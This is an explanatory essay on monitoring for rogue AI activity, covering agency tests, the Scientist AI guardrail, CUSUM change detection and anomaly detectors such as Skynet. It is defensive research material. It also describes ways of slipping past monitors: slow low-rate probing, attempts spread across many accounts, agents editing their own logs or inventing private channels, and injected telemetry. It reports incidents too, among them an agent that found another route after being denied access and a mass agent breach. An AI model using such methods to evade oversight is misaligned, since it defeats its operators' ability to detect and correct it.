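# Continuous monitoring for rogue AI activity: does it need an agent or only detectors and people?

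## What separates an always-on monitor from an agent?

Continuous monitoring for rogue AI activity means constantly collecting records from computers, networks and online services and checking them for signs that an AI system has overstepped its permissions. *Rogue AI activity* means actions by an AI system that its operators did not authorise, whether or not anyone intended them. It covers both a model that copies files to an outside server without being told to and a model that an intruder has hijacked. Security teams have long monitored for human intruders in this way. It is less clear whether monitoring AI systems requires an AI agent, a program with something like goals, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an agent.

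Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a working example. The service runs alongside the AI agents that customers host on Google's platform. A watcher process gathers information about each running workload, and a second group of detectors reads the audit logs, which record which account called which API. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program make requests of another.) One detector fires when a service account, an identity that software uses in place of a person, makes an unauthorised API call to an outside project through an AI agent. This finding is Low severity by default. Another fires when an agent's account looks up its own roles and permissions, with Low severity if the request was authorised and High if it was not. Findings reach the customer's security console in near-real time, at any hour.

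Three groups can run this kind of monitoring. A model's developer can monitor its own systems, where it trains and tests the model and where its staff use it. A cloud or model provider can monitor its platform, as Google Cloud does, where most of the agents belong to customers. Everyone else, from a bank to a public code library, can monitor their own machines and the public internet, often without knowing whether a visitor is a person, a script or an AI.

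### From telemetry to response

*Telemetry* is the records that computers, networks, cloud services and APIs produce about what happens on them. A *detector* turns telemetry into a score or an alert. The *monitor* is the whole system, including the people, that collects telemetry, scores it, raises alerts and brings them to a decision. Much of the confusion about whether monitoring has goals comes from using "monitor" and "detector" interchangeably.

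Monitoring has six stages: collect, score, alert, triage, respond and update. Detectors score the telemetry as it comes in, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. *Triage* means deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and who must act. A response might be to revoke a credential, stop a workload or call a customer. Engineers then update the detectors based on what they missed or wrongly flagged. Google Cloud's service automates the first three stages, and the customer reviews the findings.

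Detectors differ in what they compare the telemetry with. A *signature* is a written pattern of known bad activity. Google Cloud uses something like signatures when it checks programs against its threat intelligence, or web addresses against a list of unsafe sites. An *anomaly detector* flags departures from a learned baseline of normal activity. Google Cloud comes close to this when it flags a process for opening a command shell that it normally never opens. The service also uses machine-learning models to classify scripts as malicious or not based on their content, which Google Cloud says lets it catch novel code as well as known code. Any of these can be a *fixed classifier*, a detector whose rules or parameters do not change while it is in use. Even a neural network with billions of parameters is a fixed classifier if nobody alters them between releases.

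A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real. A detector can have a very low false-positive rate and still have poor precision, because harmless events are so numerous. *Drift* is change over time in what normal or hostile activity looks like, and it makes a fixed detector less accurate even if nobody is trying to fool it. An *adaptive adversary* does try to fool the detector, by changing its behaviour in response to the monitor.

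Some intrusions raise no alert. In *threat hunting*, analysts search telemetry for these intrusions by testing hypotheses, such as that someone is using a stolen credential from an unfamiliar region. Hunting involves *open-ended planning*, which means choosing steps toward a goal without a sequence fixed in advance. The case for needing an agent is stronger for hunting than for any other part of monitoring.

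### Four properties that people run together

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions for their effect on an outcome and would choose differently if the effects were different. Security writers often use the word to mean more than this. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous monitoring among the uses that agentic capabilities make possible, and the top level of its autonomy scale is a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. That description combines running without pause, keeping a memory, learning, and choosing actions to bring about an outcome, but ordinary machines have some of these properties without the others.

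A thermostat runs all winter. The simplest kind stores nothing about yesterday and learns nothing. A spam filter runs all year, stores counts of words and senders, and revises the counts whenever a user marks a message as junk, so it has three of the four properties. To see that it lacks the fourth, suppose that somebody swaps the folders, so that messages with the label "spam" land in the inbox and the rest go to junk. If the filter chose labels for their effect, it would reverse them. An ordinary filter goes on labelling the lottery scams as spam, and so delivers them. (Users' complaints might eventually retrain it, and learning from feedback on its own outputs can create incentives of a kind, which is a complication for anyone who wants to keep a monitor up to date.)

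An autonomous security agent has all four. Lazer and colleagues describe systems that retain context across events, extend monitoring from one account to related users, machines and network flows, and fetch more logs when a first detection seems to warrant it. If such a system is assigned to contain an intrusion and told in its instructions that isolating a certain machine would also cut off the backups, it will tend to choose another step.

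Classical monitoring evaluates predefined streams of data against fixed thresholds and rules. Lazer and colleagues argue that static rules struggle when workloads and attacks change. They are probably right, but people can update the rules, so this does not show that the monitor needed the ability to plan.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) turns the folder-swapping idea into a formal test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

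Their example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

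and heading left with probability 0.30, so the mouse heads right. Now an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two figures trade places, and the mouse takes to heading left. The experimenter has changed only the way in which moves lead to cheese, and the mouse's rule has changed in response. A rock that happens to block a water pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

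Kenton and colleagues build an algorithm from such experiments. It changes the rule behind each variable (its "mechanism"), one at a time, and records which other rules change in response. To separate goals from means, it repeats the experiment after cutting a variable off from everything downstream. Once position no longer leads to cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in how slippery the ice is. But it still responds to changes in where the cheese is, even if getting the cheese leads to nothing further. The algorithm therefore identifies the cheese as the goal and the mouse's move as the decision.

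Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They count the training process as an agent, but in general not the frozen policy it produces. Frozen parameters do not always settle the matter, however. People pass the test partly because one can tell them that the effects of their actions have changed. A language-model agent with frozen parameters may pass for the same reason, if a sentence in its instructions about a changed tool leads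 it to choose a different one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test because Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and because their algorithm finds an agent in one version of a causal model but not in another that is essentially the same. It adds that the algorithm is theoretical and cannot be applied in practice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the classification of variables depends on which ones the modeller includes, and that how coarsely the modeller defines them may affect whether the algorithm finds any agent. These problems matter less for detectors, because engineers can read a detector's rule and work out what it would do without running a discovery algorithm.

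An older proposal does without experiments on the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system pursues it more or less competently. With a prior probability of one half for each, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

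where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and D the same for the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, their figures put the odds at roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Twenty-five steps of running in circles came out overwhelmingly as a device. So did a walk along the walls, although an onlooker might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid them. "When there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the path well enough.

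The two accounts disagree about AlphaGo's policy network, the component of DeepMind's Go program that picks a move from the position on the board. A full list of its weights would be very long and "it wants to win at the game of go" is short, so Orseau and colleagues think the network strongly invites description as an agent. The test of Kenton and colleagues places the agency in the training process instead. The accounts would disagree in the same way about a large neural detector with a good record, since "it tries to catch intruders" is also shorter than its weights. Kenton and colleagues object that the older measure considers only what a system actually does, so it cannot distinguish a system that aims at a goal from one whose behaviour happens to fit that goal. This objection seems decisive for judging detectors. Engineers tune a good detector until its behaviour looks purposeful, so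 the test has to be whether it would behave differently if its alerts had different effects.

A detector with a fixed threshold computes a score s(x) from the record x of an API call and raises an alert whenever s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a number that an engineer chose. Neither s nor τ depends on what happens after an alert. Given the same records, the detector would therefore raise the same alerts even if they went to a mailbox that nobody opens or triggered a switch that gives the caller more access instead of less. Running for ten years would not change this, and neither would adding memory by having x cover the last thousand calls instead of one.

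### Scientist AI

A monitor that only applies a threshold to a simple score is easy to distinguish from an agent. But a monitor may need a detector that understands code, people and consequences far better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in several papers that such competence need not bring goals with it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) sets out the mathematics for a run-time check that uses several theories about the world to estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm. Weighting the theories equally gives an average estimate. Using the most pessimistic theory gives an upper bound on the true probability, although the bound itself holds only with some probability.

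*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit uncertainty. One use would be as a guardrail. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm from an action proposed by another AI, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

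The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), replaces the earlier paper's broader plan for avoiding agency with a condition on training. The central component, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data, and no training step may reward it for the effects its answers have in use. The data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor treats human expressions of goals as evidence to explain rather than behavior to imitate. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes this as having no stake in the outcomes. The formal condition, consequence-invariance, is closely related to the causal test. Under this condition, the Predictor's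 answers should stay the same if future events that are indistinguishable under the prior are rearranged.

Some consequences still have to count for something, or there would be no guardrail. Ordinary code outside the Predictor handles this. It asks for the probability of a harmful event H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer, and it withholds when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

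where Q is the Predictor's estimate and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If harm has a 1% chance under silence and a 2% chance after release, the difference is about 0.70, and an α of 0.5 would stop the answer. Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H, and they require the selection criteria outside the Predictor to be explicit and open to audit. The system therefore still has a goal, in a place where an auditor can find it.

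The safety argument has gaps, most of which the 2026 paper lists. Its theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of error before training, and the factor by which training can raise that share. The paper argues that both are small but does not measure them. It gives requirements for marking claims and facts, but no finished algorithm. The guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Prompt injection matters for monitoring because the watched system writes part of the telemetry. The guardrail also withholds answers on the assumption that this is the cautious choice, but silence from a monitor can be dangerous, so doubtful cases would need another default, such as going to a person.

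*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma for the 2025 proposal. If a Scientist AI filters prompts for a more powerful agent, the paper's theorems show that it cannot reliably block all the harmful ones. If it is as intelligent as the agent, as Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be, it is unclear why anyone would run the untrusted agent. This objection is strongest against a filter that has to stop all harm in advance. A monitor reads records of past actions, can review them more than once and can pass them to people, so it is still useful if it catches only some of the harmful ones. The dilemma suggests modest expectations of a weak detector that watches a much stronger system.

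### Where the goals of a whole monitor reside

A reasonable objection, though, is that nobody runs a detector alone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and describes an agentic system as an interaction between humans, agents and their environment. On that view, a detector combined with analysts, a script that revokes credentials and a team that rewrites the rules every week does adapt when its actions stop working, so the whole monitor is an agent by the causal test.

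The objection is correct, and Kenton and colleagues supply an argument for it. Their example is a learning system with two parts, a critic that tries to predict the reward and an actor that chooses actions on the critic's advice. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. An auditor who cleared a monitor one component at a time could make the same mistake.

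So we need to find out which part of the monitor would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose that revoking a certain credential turns out to shut down a hospital's booking system. The detector keeps flagging that credential. If the script is a fixed rule that answers High severity with revocation, it keeps revoking, just as the thermostat keeps switching on a heater that now cools. The analyst overrides the script, and the engineer rewrites it. The goals belong to these people and to whoever decided what the monitor is for. They are written into the list of events worth detecting, the threshold, the severity grades and the response instructions, all of which others can read and dispute. If the staff go home, the machinery repeats its last instructions and does not search for another way to keep intruders out. The drawback is that the monitor adapts only as fast as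 people notice a problem.

This changes once a component chooses its own responses. A security agent in place of the script might spot the trouble at the hospital and pick a milder measure within seconds, which is an advantage. But it would choose on grounds that nobody wrote down. Part of its goal would be in its instructions and part in its trained parameters, where an auditor can read much less. Lazer and colleagues rate the most autonomous systems on their scale as very high risk and hard to audit.

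## How does a detector run for months without a plan?

Some rogue activity shows up only over weeks, as a slight rise in a count that was never zero. A detector that judges each hour separately will probably miss it, but one that keeps a running total may catch it. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a good way to keep this total. His method stores one number between observations and doesn't try to predict what an intruder will do next.

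### The CUSUM rule

Take a service account whose requests a platform sometimes denies, because tokens expire and files move. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of hourly denials in normal times, and f₁ the distribution once something has gone wrong. For a new count x, the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

is positive if the count is more probable under f₁ and negative if it is more probable under f₀. Page's rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds up these values but never lets the total drop below zero:

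S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), with S_0 = 0.

It raises an alarm when S_n reaches a threshold h.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains why this works. In normal times ℓ is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average of ℓ is D(f₁‖f₀), which is positive, so the sum climbs. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from f₁ can be recognized as not coming from f₀. Without the floor at zero, a quiet year would leave a large negative total, and an intruder could misbehave for months before the sum climbed back to zero.

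An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting "information loss" and give an example of a change that is not visible in a plot. They drew random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and moved the mean from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th draw. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 draws later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but also raised a false alarm at draw 112.

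The trade-off follows simple arithmetic. If nothing ever changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h. If something does change, the average delay is roughly

h / D(f₁‖f₀).

The delay formula holds in the limit of large h and is only a rough guide at ordinary thresholds. Single runs also vary a lot. In Xie and colleagues' example, D is 0.005, so the formula gives a delay of 400 draws, and their delay of 60 draws was lucky. Veeravalli and Banerjee ran a related rule on the same kind of sequence and needed about 500 draws.

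### A worked example

Suppose that denials arrive independently at 2 an hour, and that the rate rises to 4 when an agent starts trying things it has no permission for. With Poisson counts, the log-likelihood ratio works out as

ℓ(x) = x ln 2 − 2.

An hour without denials subtracts 2 from the sum, an hour with four adds about 0.77, and an hour with six adds about 2.16. Setting h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 gives an average of at least 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, between false alarms. The divergence is 4 ln 2 − 2 ≈ 0.77, so the delay is about 9.21 / 0.77 ≈ 12 hours.

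A Shewhart chart with comparable protection against false alarms would raise an alarm at ten or more denials in a single hour, which happens about once in 21,500 hours in normal times. At 4 denials an hour, the chart would take about 120 hours on average to raise an alarm, ten times as long as CUSUM, because it ignores elevated counts below ten.

Now suppose the agent makes fewer attempts, so the rate rises only to 2.2. The divergence falls to 2.2 ln 1.1 − 0.2 ≈ 0.0097, and even a detector tuned to this shift needs about 950 hours, or 40 days. By then the account has made about 190 more denied requests than usual, compared with 24 at the higher rate. For a small rise δ above a normal rate λ, the divergence is roughly δ² / 2λ, so halving the rise quadruples the delay and doubles the number of extra attempts before the alarm. A detector can still find slow activity, but an intruder who is willing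 to wait can get more done first.

A detector can also miss a rise smaller than the one it was tuned for. The detector built for a rise to 4 subtracts 2 from its sum every hour and adds 0.69 for each denial. At 2.2 denials an hour the sum still drifts downwards, and only a chance run of denials would carry it to the threshold. In effect, this detector misses any lasting rate below about 2.9. Engineers can catch smaller rises by running several sums on the same counts, each tuned to a different shift. Each sum requires one stored number and can add false alarms.

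False alarms can be made much rarer here with relatively little extra delay. Raising the guaranteed average time between them from 10,000 hours to 100,000 adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the threshold. Detection then takes three hours longer in the louder case and about ten days longer in the slow case.

### Could a planner do better?

Gary Lorden gave the first theoretical guarantee for CUSUM in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, credits him with the first minimax theory of the problem, which judges each rule by its worst case. He compared the average detection delays of all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ, assuming that the change comes at the worst moment and after the worst possible run of earlier observations. As γ grows, this delay is at least roughly ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀) for any rule, and CUSUM attains the bound. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM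 is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, not just in the limit. CUSUM's worst case, a change that arrives while the sum is at zero, is fairly ordinary.

"Every rule" includes any procedure that decides when to raise the alarm from the observations so far, so a planning agent with the same stream of counts could not beat CUSUM by this measure. Watching does not alter the counts, which leaves the agent nothing to plan. An agent could do better only by fetching other data, which the theorem does not cover.

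The designer does the planning for these rules once, before the detector runs. In a version of the problem due to Shiryaev, the change has a known probability ρ of arriving at each step, and the aim is to minimise the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee solve it by dynamic programming, which compares the expected loss from raising the alarm now with the expected loss from waiting, taking all future steps into account. The solution is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed threshold. The detector stores only that probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation and compares with the threshold.

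The guarantees assume independent observations and a designer who knows both f₀ and f₁. Real telemetry meets neither assumption, because denials come in bursts when a server fails and nobody knows f₁ for an attack that has not happened yet. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes that the optimality results apply to the true log-likelihood ratio, and it claims no optimality for rules that approximate it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions to dependent data, but the designer must still know how the data behave before and after the change. The 12 hours and 950 hours above are therefore close to the best case, and a real monitor with the same false-alarm limit would usually be slower.

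Security researchers have long used these methods. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied a sequential test to port scans, in which an attacker tries many network addresses in search of a vulnerable server. Harmless hosts and scanners differ in how often their connections to newly visited addresses succeed (see the dissertation *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models*). The detector adds each success or failure to a running score for that host. A detector could score an AI agent's denied requests in much the same way.

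### What different detectors store

CUSUM tracks a number that somebody chose in advance. But much of what an AI agent does shows up in text, tool calls and the order of events. Detectors for these differ mainly in what they store.

A signature detector stores its patterns and, for patterns that span several events, records how far each account has progressed. It catches only activity that matches a pattern somebody has written, but an analyst can see immediately why it fired. An anomaly detector stores a summary of normal behaviour, such as which services an account calls and how often. It can catch an attack that nobody has described, provided the attack changes behaviour that the summary covers.

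A detector's summary of normal behaviour has to fit the kind of actor it monitors. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, notes that work at 3 a.m. may be suspicious for an employee but not for an AI agent. An agent may also call dozens of services within seconds during one ordinary task. The piece recommends a separate baseline for each agent. Exabeam sells behavioural analytics, so it has an interest in that recommendation, but the reasoning seems right. The piece also warns that individually legitimate steps can add up to something harmful.

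A run that reads customer files, compresses them and then contacts an unfamiliar server might pass a separate check on each step. Catching the combination takes a sequence model, which learns patterns from many whole runs and compares the current run with them. It has to store the learned parameters and a record of the run so far.

### Skynet

In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind for systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. The detector turns each run into a graph, using records that such systems already keep. Each node is a step, such as a plan, a tool call or a message, and each arrow shows that one step came before another, delegated work to it or supplied it with data.

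Training uses only harmless runs, with no attacks to contrast them with, so Zhang and colleagues create their own contrasting examples. From each run they make a harmless variant, for instance by rewording some notes or swapping two independent steps, and several damaged variants. Each damaged variant breaks one regularity by as little as possible: an agent acts outside its role, a step takes data from the wrong source, a hand-off goes missing, or a retry loop runs too long. Two neural networks, one for the content of the steps and one for the shape of the graph, learn to place a run near its harmless variant and far from the damaged ones.

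Together the networks turn a run G into a point z(G) in a space with many dimensions. A clustering algorithm summarises the harmless training runs as 150 typical points c_k, and the anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest of them:

S(G) = min_k ‖z(G) − c_k‖².

The threshold is a high percentile of the scores from harmless training runs. The 150 points matter because harmless agents work in many different ways. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 points with a single one, the share of anomalies the detector caught fell from about 95% to 66% in that experiment. Once training ends, the networks, the points and the threshold stay fixed. The detector can score a finished run or rescore an unfinished one after every step, which took about a tenth of a second on average at the slowest stage they report.

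The main test used 562 harmless runs left out of the detector's training and 808 anomalous runs from three public benchmarks. The detector wrongly flagged five of the harmless runs (0.89%). It caught all 111 runs from Agent-SafetyBench, which come from safety red-teaming, and all 200 from AgentErrorBench, which collects agents' own failures. It caught 82.7% of the 497 more varied runs from ATBench, and 89.4% of all the anomalous runs. It did worst where an anomalous run looked most like a harmless one. It caught every ATBench run that involved a malicious tool, but only 74% of those in which instructions hidden in other material had misled the agent.

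A simpler method, a graph autoencoder that flags graphs it cannot reconstruct well, came fairly close to Skynet. It caught 86.9% of the anomalies with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Skynet's more elaborate training therefore helps mainly by reducing false positives, which is useful when harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The perfect scores are harder to interpret. All the harmless runs come from one collection, built on simulated household tasks, science tasks and online shopping. Most of the anomalous runs come from elsewhere and involve other tasks and tools, so a detector could score well partly by telling the collections apart. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that independent benchmarks guard against bias in the design, but they report no test on harmless runs from the same sources as the attacks. That test would show how often Skynet flags a harmless agent doing an unfamiliar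 job. Many of the runs in AgentErrorBench are failures such as an inefficient plan or a misjudgement of progress. Catching them is useful to whoever runs the agent, but in a monitor for rogue activity those alerts would be false alarms.

### A language model with a fixed prompt

A language model can also score a run by reading its record. An engineer prompts the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that an agent exceeded its instructions, attaches the record of one run, and compares the rating with a threshold. The model may write several paragraphs of reasoning first, but the output is still a score s(x) for a record x. The model fetches no further logs, keeps nothing for the next run and receives no information about what happened after an alert. With its parameters and prompt frozen, it is a fixed classifier, though it draws on far more knowledge of code and people than a hand-written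 rule does. Its scores may differ slightly between two readings of the same record, but that variation is noise in a classifier and doesn't make the model an agent.

Even a frozen language model can respond to what it reads about consequences, so engineers should leave the effects of a high score out of the prompt. In testing, they can add invented consequences and check whether the scores change. They have less control over the record the model reads, because the monitored agent wrote part of it. If the model can choose which logs to open next or which account to suspend, it is no longer just a classifier.

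According to The Indian Express, researchers at METR, an organisation that studies AI safety, recently described a basic monitor close to this design. An AI system reviews each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If the reviewer judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a person. METR found several ways this can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, it may never reach the monitor, it may evade detection, or the person may wrongly clear it. Better criteria would help with the first problem and fuller coverage with the second, and neither requires the monitor to plan.

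More elaborate reasoning does not guarantee better detection either. Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about another agent's actions, and it caught only 11% of the anomalies at the same false-positive rate as Skynet. But they gave every method the same graph inputs, which may suit a text-based tool badly, so this result is weak evidence of how well a language model could detect anomalies from the full record.

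### Unusual is not the same as hostile

A detector that learns from normal activity depends on harmful activity looking unusual. Sommer and Paxson questioned this assumption for network intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers in that field had proposed many anomaly detectors, but few operators used them.

Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen before. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and treats everything else as suspect. This is the "closed world" of the title, and it would be safe only if the training data covered everything harmless. Network traffic varies too much for that, since new software, a changed backup schedule or a misconfigured server can all produce traffic that isn't in the training data.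 The detector reports only that an event is different, and somebody still has to work out whether the difference matters. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap, and they recommend that designers pick a specific threat and keep the detector's scope narrow.

The argument applies at least as strongly to AI agents. Developers give them new tools and replace the underlying model, and either change can alter an agent's behaviour overnight. An agent may also do something it has never done before because a user gave it a new kind of task. Conversely, Skynet missed hijacked agents whose runs looked ordinary. A better model of normal behaviour would reduce both false alarms and misses, but it would not show what the agent had permission to do.

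By this standard, a count of denied requests is a good thing to monitor. It has few possible explanations, and each denial already reflects someone's decision about what the account may do.

### Four blind spots

Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express in 2026 that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination between several agents, agents that edit their own activity logs, and agents that use an authorised tool for an unintended purpose.

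Storing more state lets a detector catch slow attempts, but with the delay shown in the CUSUM example. Arora's example needs even less stored state. An OpenAI agent was collecting public data on medical spending, and when the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora thinks the system should have treated this sequence as a red flag. A rule to detect it must store the denial, which is trivial, and recognise the later request as another route to the same data. Recognising the second route may require a map of which addresses lead where, or a language-model classifier, but neither has to plan.

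Arora also describes a slower problem, in which an agent gradually gains tools and access until it does far more than anyone approved. To catch this, the detector should store the original approval and compare the agent's current tools and access with it. An anomaly detector that relearns its baseline every month would treat the gradual growth as normal.

Pooling data across accounts makes coordinated activity faster to detect. Suppose that a hundred accounts each go from 2 denials an hour to 2.2. A detector on any one account needs about 950 hours to detect the change. A detector on the total, which rises from 200 to 220, needs about 9.5 hours, because the divergences of independent streams add up. However, pooling makes a change in a single account slower to detect. If one account goes from 2 to 4 and the other ninety-nine stay the same, that account's own detector needs 12 hours, while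 the pooled one needs more than 900. A monitor should therefore keep a sum for each account as well as one for the total.

Human attackers have spread their activity in this way for years. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, reported 216 attempts in 32 hours to log in to one system through SSH, a standard protocol for remote login. Of these, 138 came from unique addresses. The attacker was evidently trying to stay below the limits at which common tools ban an address. But the machines tried usernames in order from "aaa", almost perfectly in step, which anyone reading the combined log could see. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, developed a method for detecting this kind of coordination. They model how often legitimate users fail to log in, look for a statistically significant change in the total number of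 failures across the site, and then identify which sources active at that time appear to have acted together.

The same approach should work on AI agents, as long as somebody has thought of the right total to compute. Arora says that none of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in a breach in July 2026 looked suspicious individually. They had also devised their own way of communicating, which existing counts may not have covered. An investigator with a hunch might find such a channel when a fixed count would miss it, so there is a case for planning when searching for new things to count. When agents from different companies work together, though, neither company holds the whole record, so even a monitor that plans well would lack part of the data unless the companies shared it.

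Edited logs are a problem with the source of the records. According to Arora, the investigation into the July breach found that about one in five of the agents had tried to tamper with their own activity records. Zhang and colleagues assume this cannot happen, since their threat model excludes any interference with the measurements. More state would not help a detector if that state came from a false record, and a planning monitor with only that record would be just as wrong. The solution is a second record that the agent cannot write to, such as the network's log of connections. A fixed rule can then compare the two and raise an alert whenever an event appears in only one.

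The misuse of authorised tools is the hardest of the four to detect, because the call itself is legitimate. Keeping more state helps when the harm lies in a combination of steps. Wider data also helps, especially a statement of the task, since a request for payroll files makes sense if the user asked for a salary report but not if they asked for a restaurant booking. A language-model classifier that receives both the task and the record can often spot the mismatch, but someone must first decide what the agent may do. Arora calls the limit of an agent's authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary", and argues that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Where the boundary is vague, the monitor can send the case to a person, who may need to ask the user what they wanted or find out why the agent had the tool. This part of the work needs something like a plan,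 because those questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

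## What traces does rogue AI activity leave, and who can see them?

A detector can only score records that somebody keeps and lets it read. An AI system acting outside its authority needs a computer to run on, a model to reason with, a network connection, credentials and usually money. Using each of these leaves a record, but different organisations hold the records, and often nobody can see enough of them to recognise what is happening.

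### Who holds which record

A developer's own cluster logs which job is using which processors. A cloud provider logs every machine a customer starts, so an agent that copied itself to rented servers would appear in those logs, although it would look like any other customer. It would need large machines, though. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports a cybersecurity director's estimate that a frontier-capable model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), and that some designs need 72 or more.

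An agent built on a commercial model sends the model provider a request at every step of its reasoning, so the provider can record what the agent read and what it decided to do. This is the most informative single record, but it may not exist because some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. The company that deploys the agent often keeps its own trace of each step and tool call, which nobody outside the company can read.

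Network records show where an agent connects but usually not what it sends, because nearly all the traffic is encrypted. The owner of a network can log every connection and every DNS lookup (a request to translate a site's name into a numerical address). Outsiders can search archives of past lookups and the public logs of newly issued website certificates. These records might reveal that somebody set up a new server, but not that an AI system did it.

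A service's operator can log which credential made each request. These logs are probably the most useful records of rogue activity, because they link each action to an identity and its permissions. But if an agent uses a stolen key, its requests appear to come from the key's owner, who can see them only by checking the service's logs.

Payments leave records with banks, cloud billing departments and, for cryptocurrency, on public ledgers. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day, at a cost of about $75. Suppose a company's daily bill for model use has a standard deviation of $500. An extra $75 a day is 0.15 standard deviations, so a CUSUM detector, which adds up small deviations over time, would need about ln(1,000) / (0.15² / 2) ≈ 614 days to detect it if the company allows one false alarm in 1,000 days. If the company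 splits the bill by credential, $75 charged to an account that normally spends nothing stands out on the first day. An agent may also pay nothing, if it breaks into other people's machines or quietly diverts computing time that it already has.

Some evidence is visible only to the victim, and nobody else learns of it unless the victim reports it. The public can see what people and agents post. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that users had shared online between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues, who report these figures, point out that they are not evidence of AI systems operating on their own in the wild. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 public websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing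 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though much of this has not been independently confirmed.

### What an outsider could detect

Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners to find out how much a monitor could do without the cooperation of AI companies. The practitioners came from fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information).

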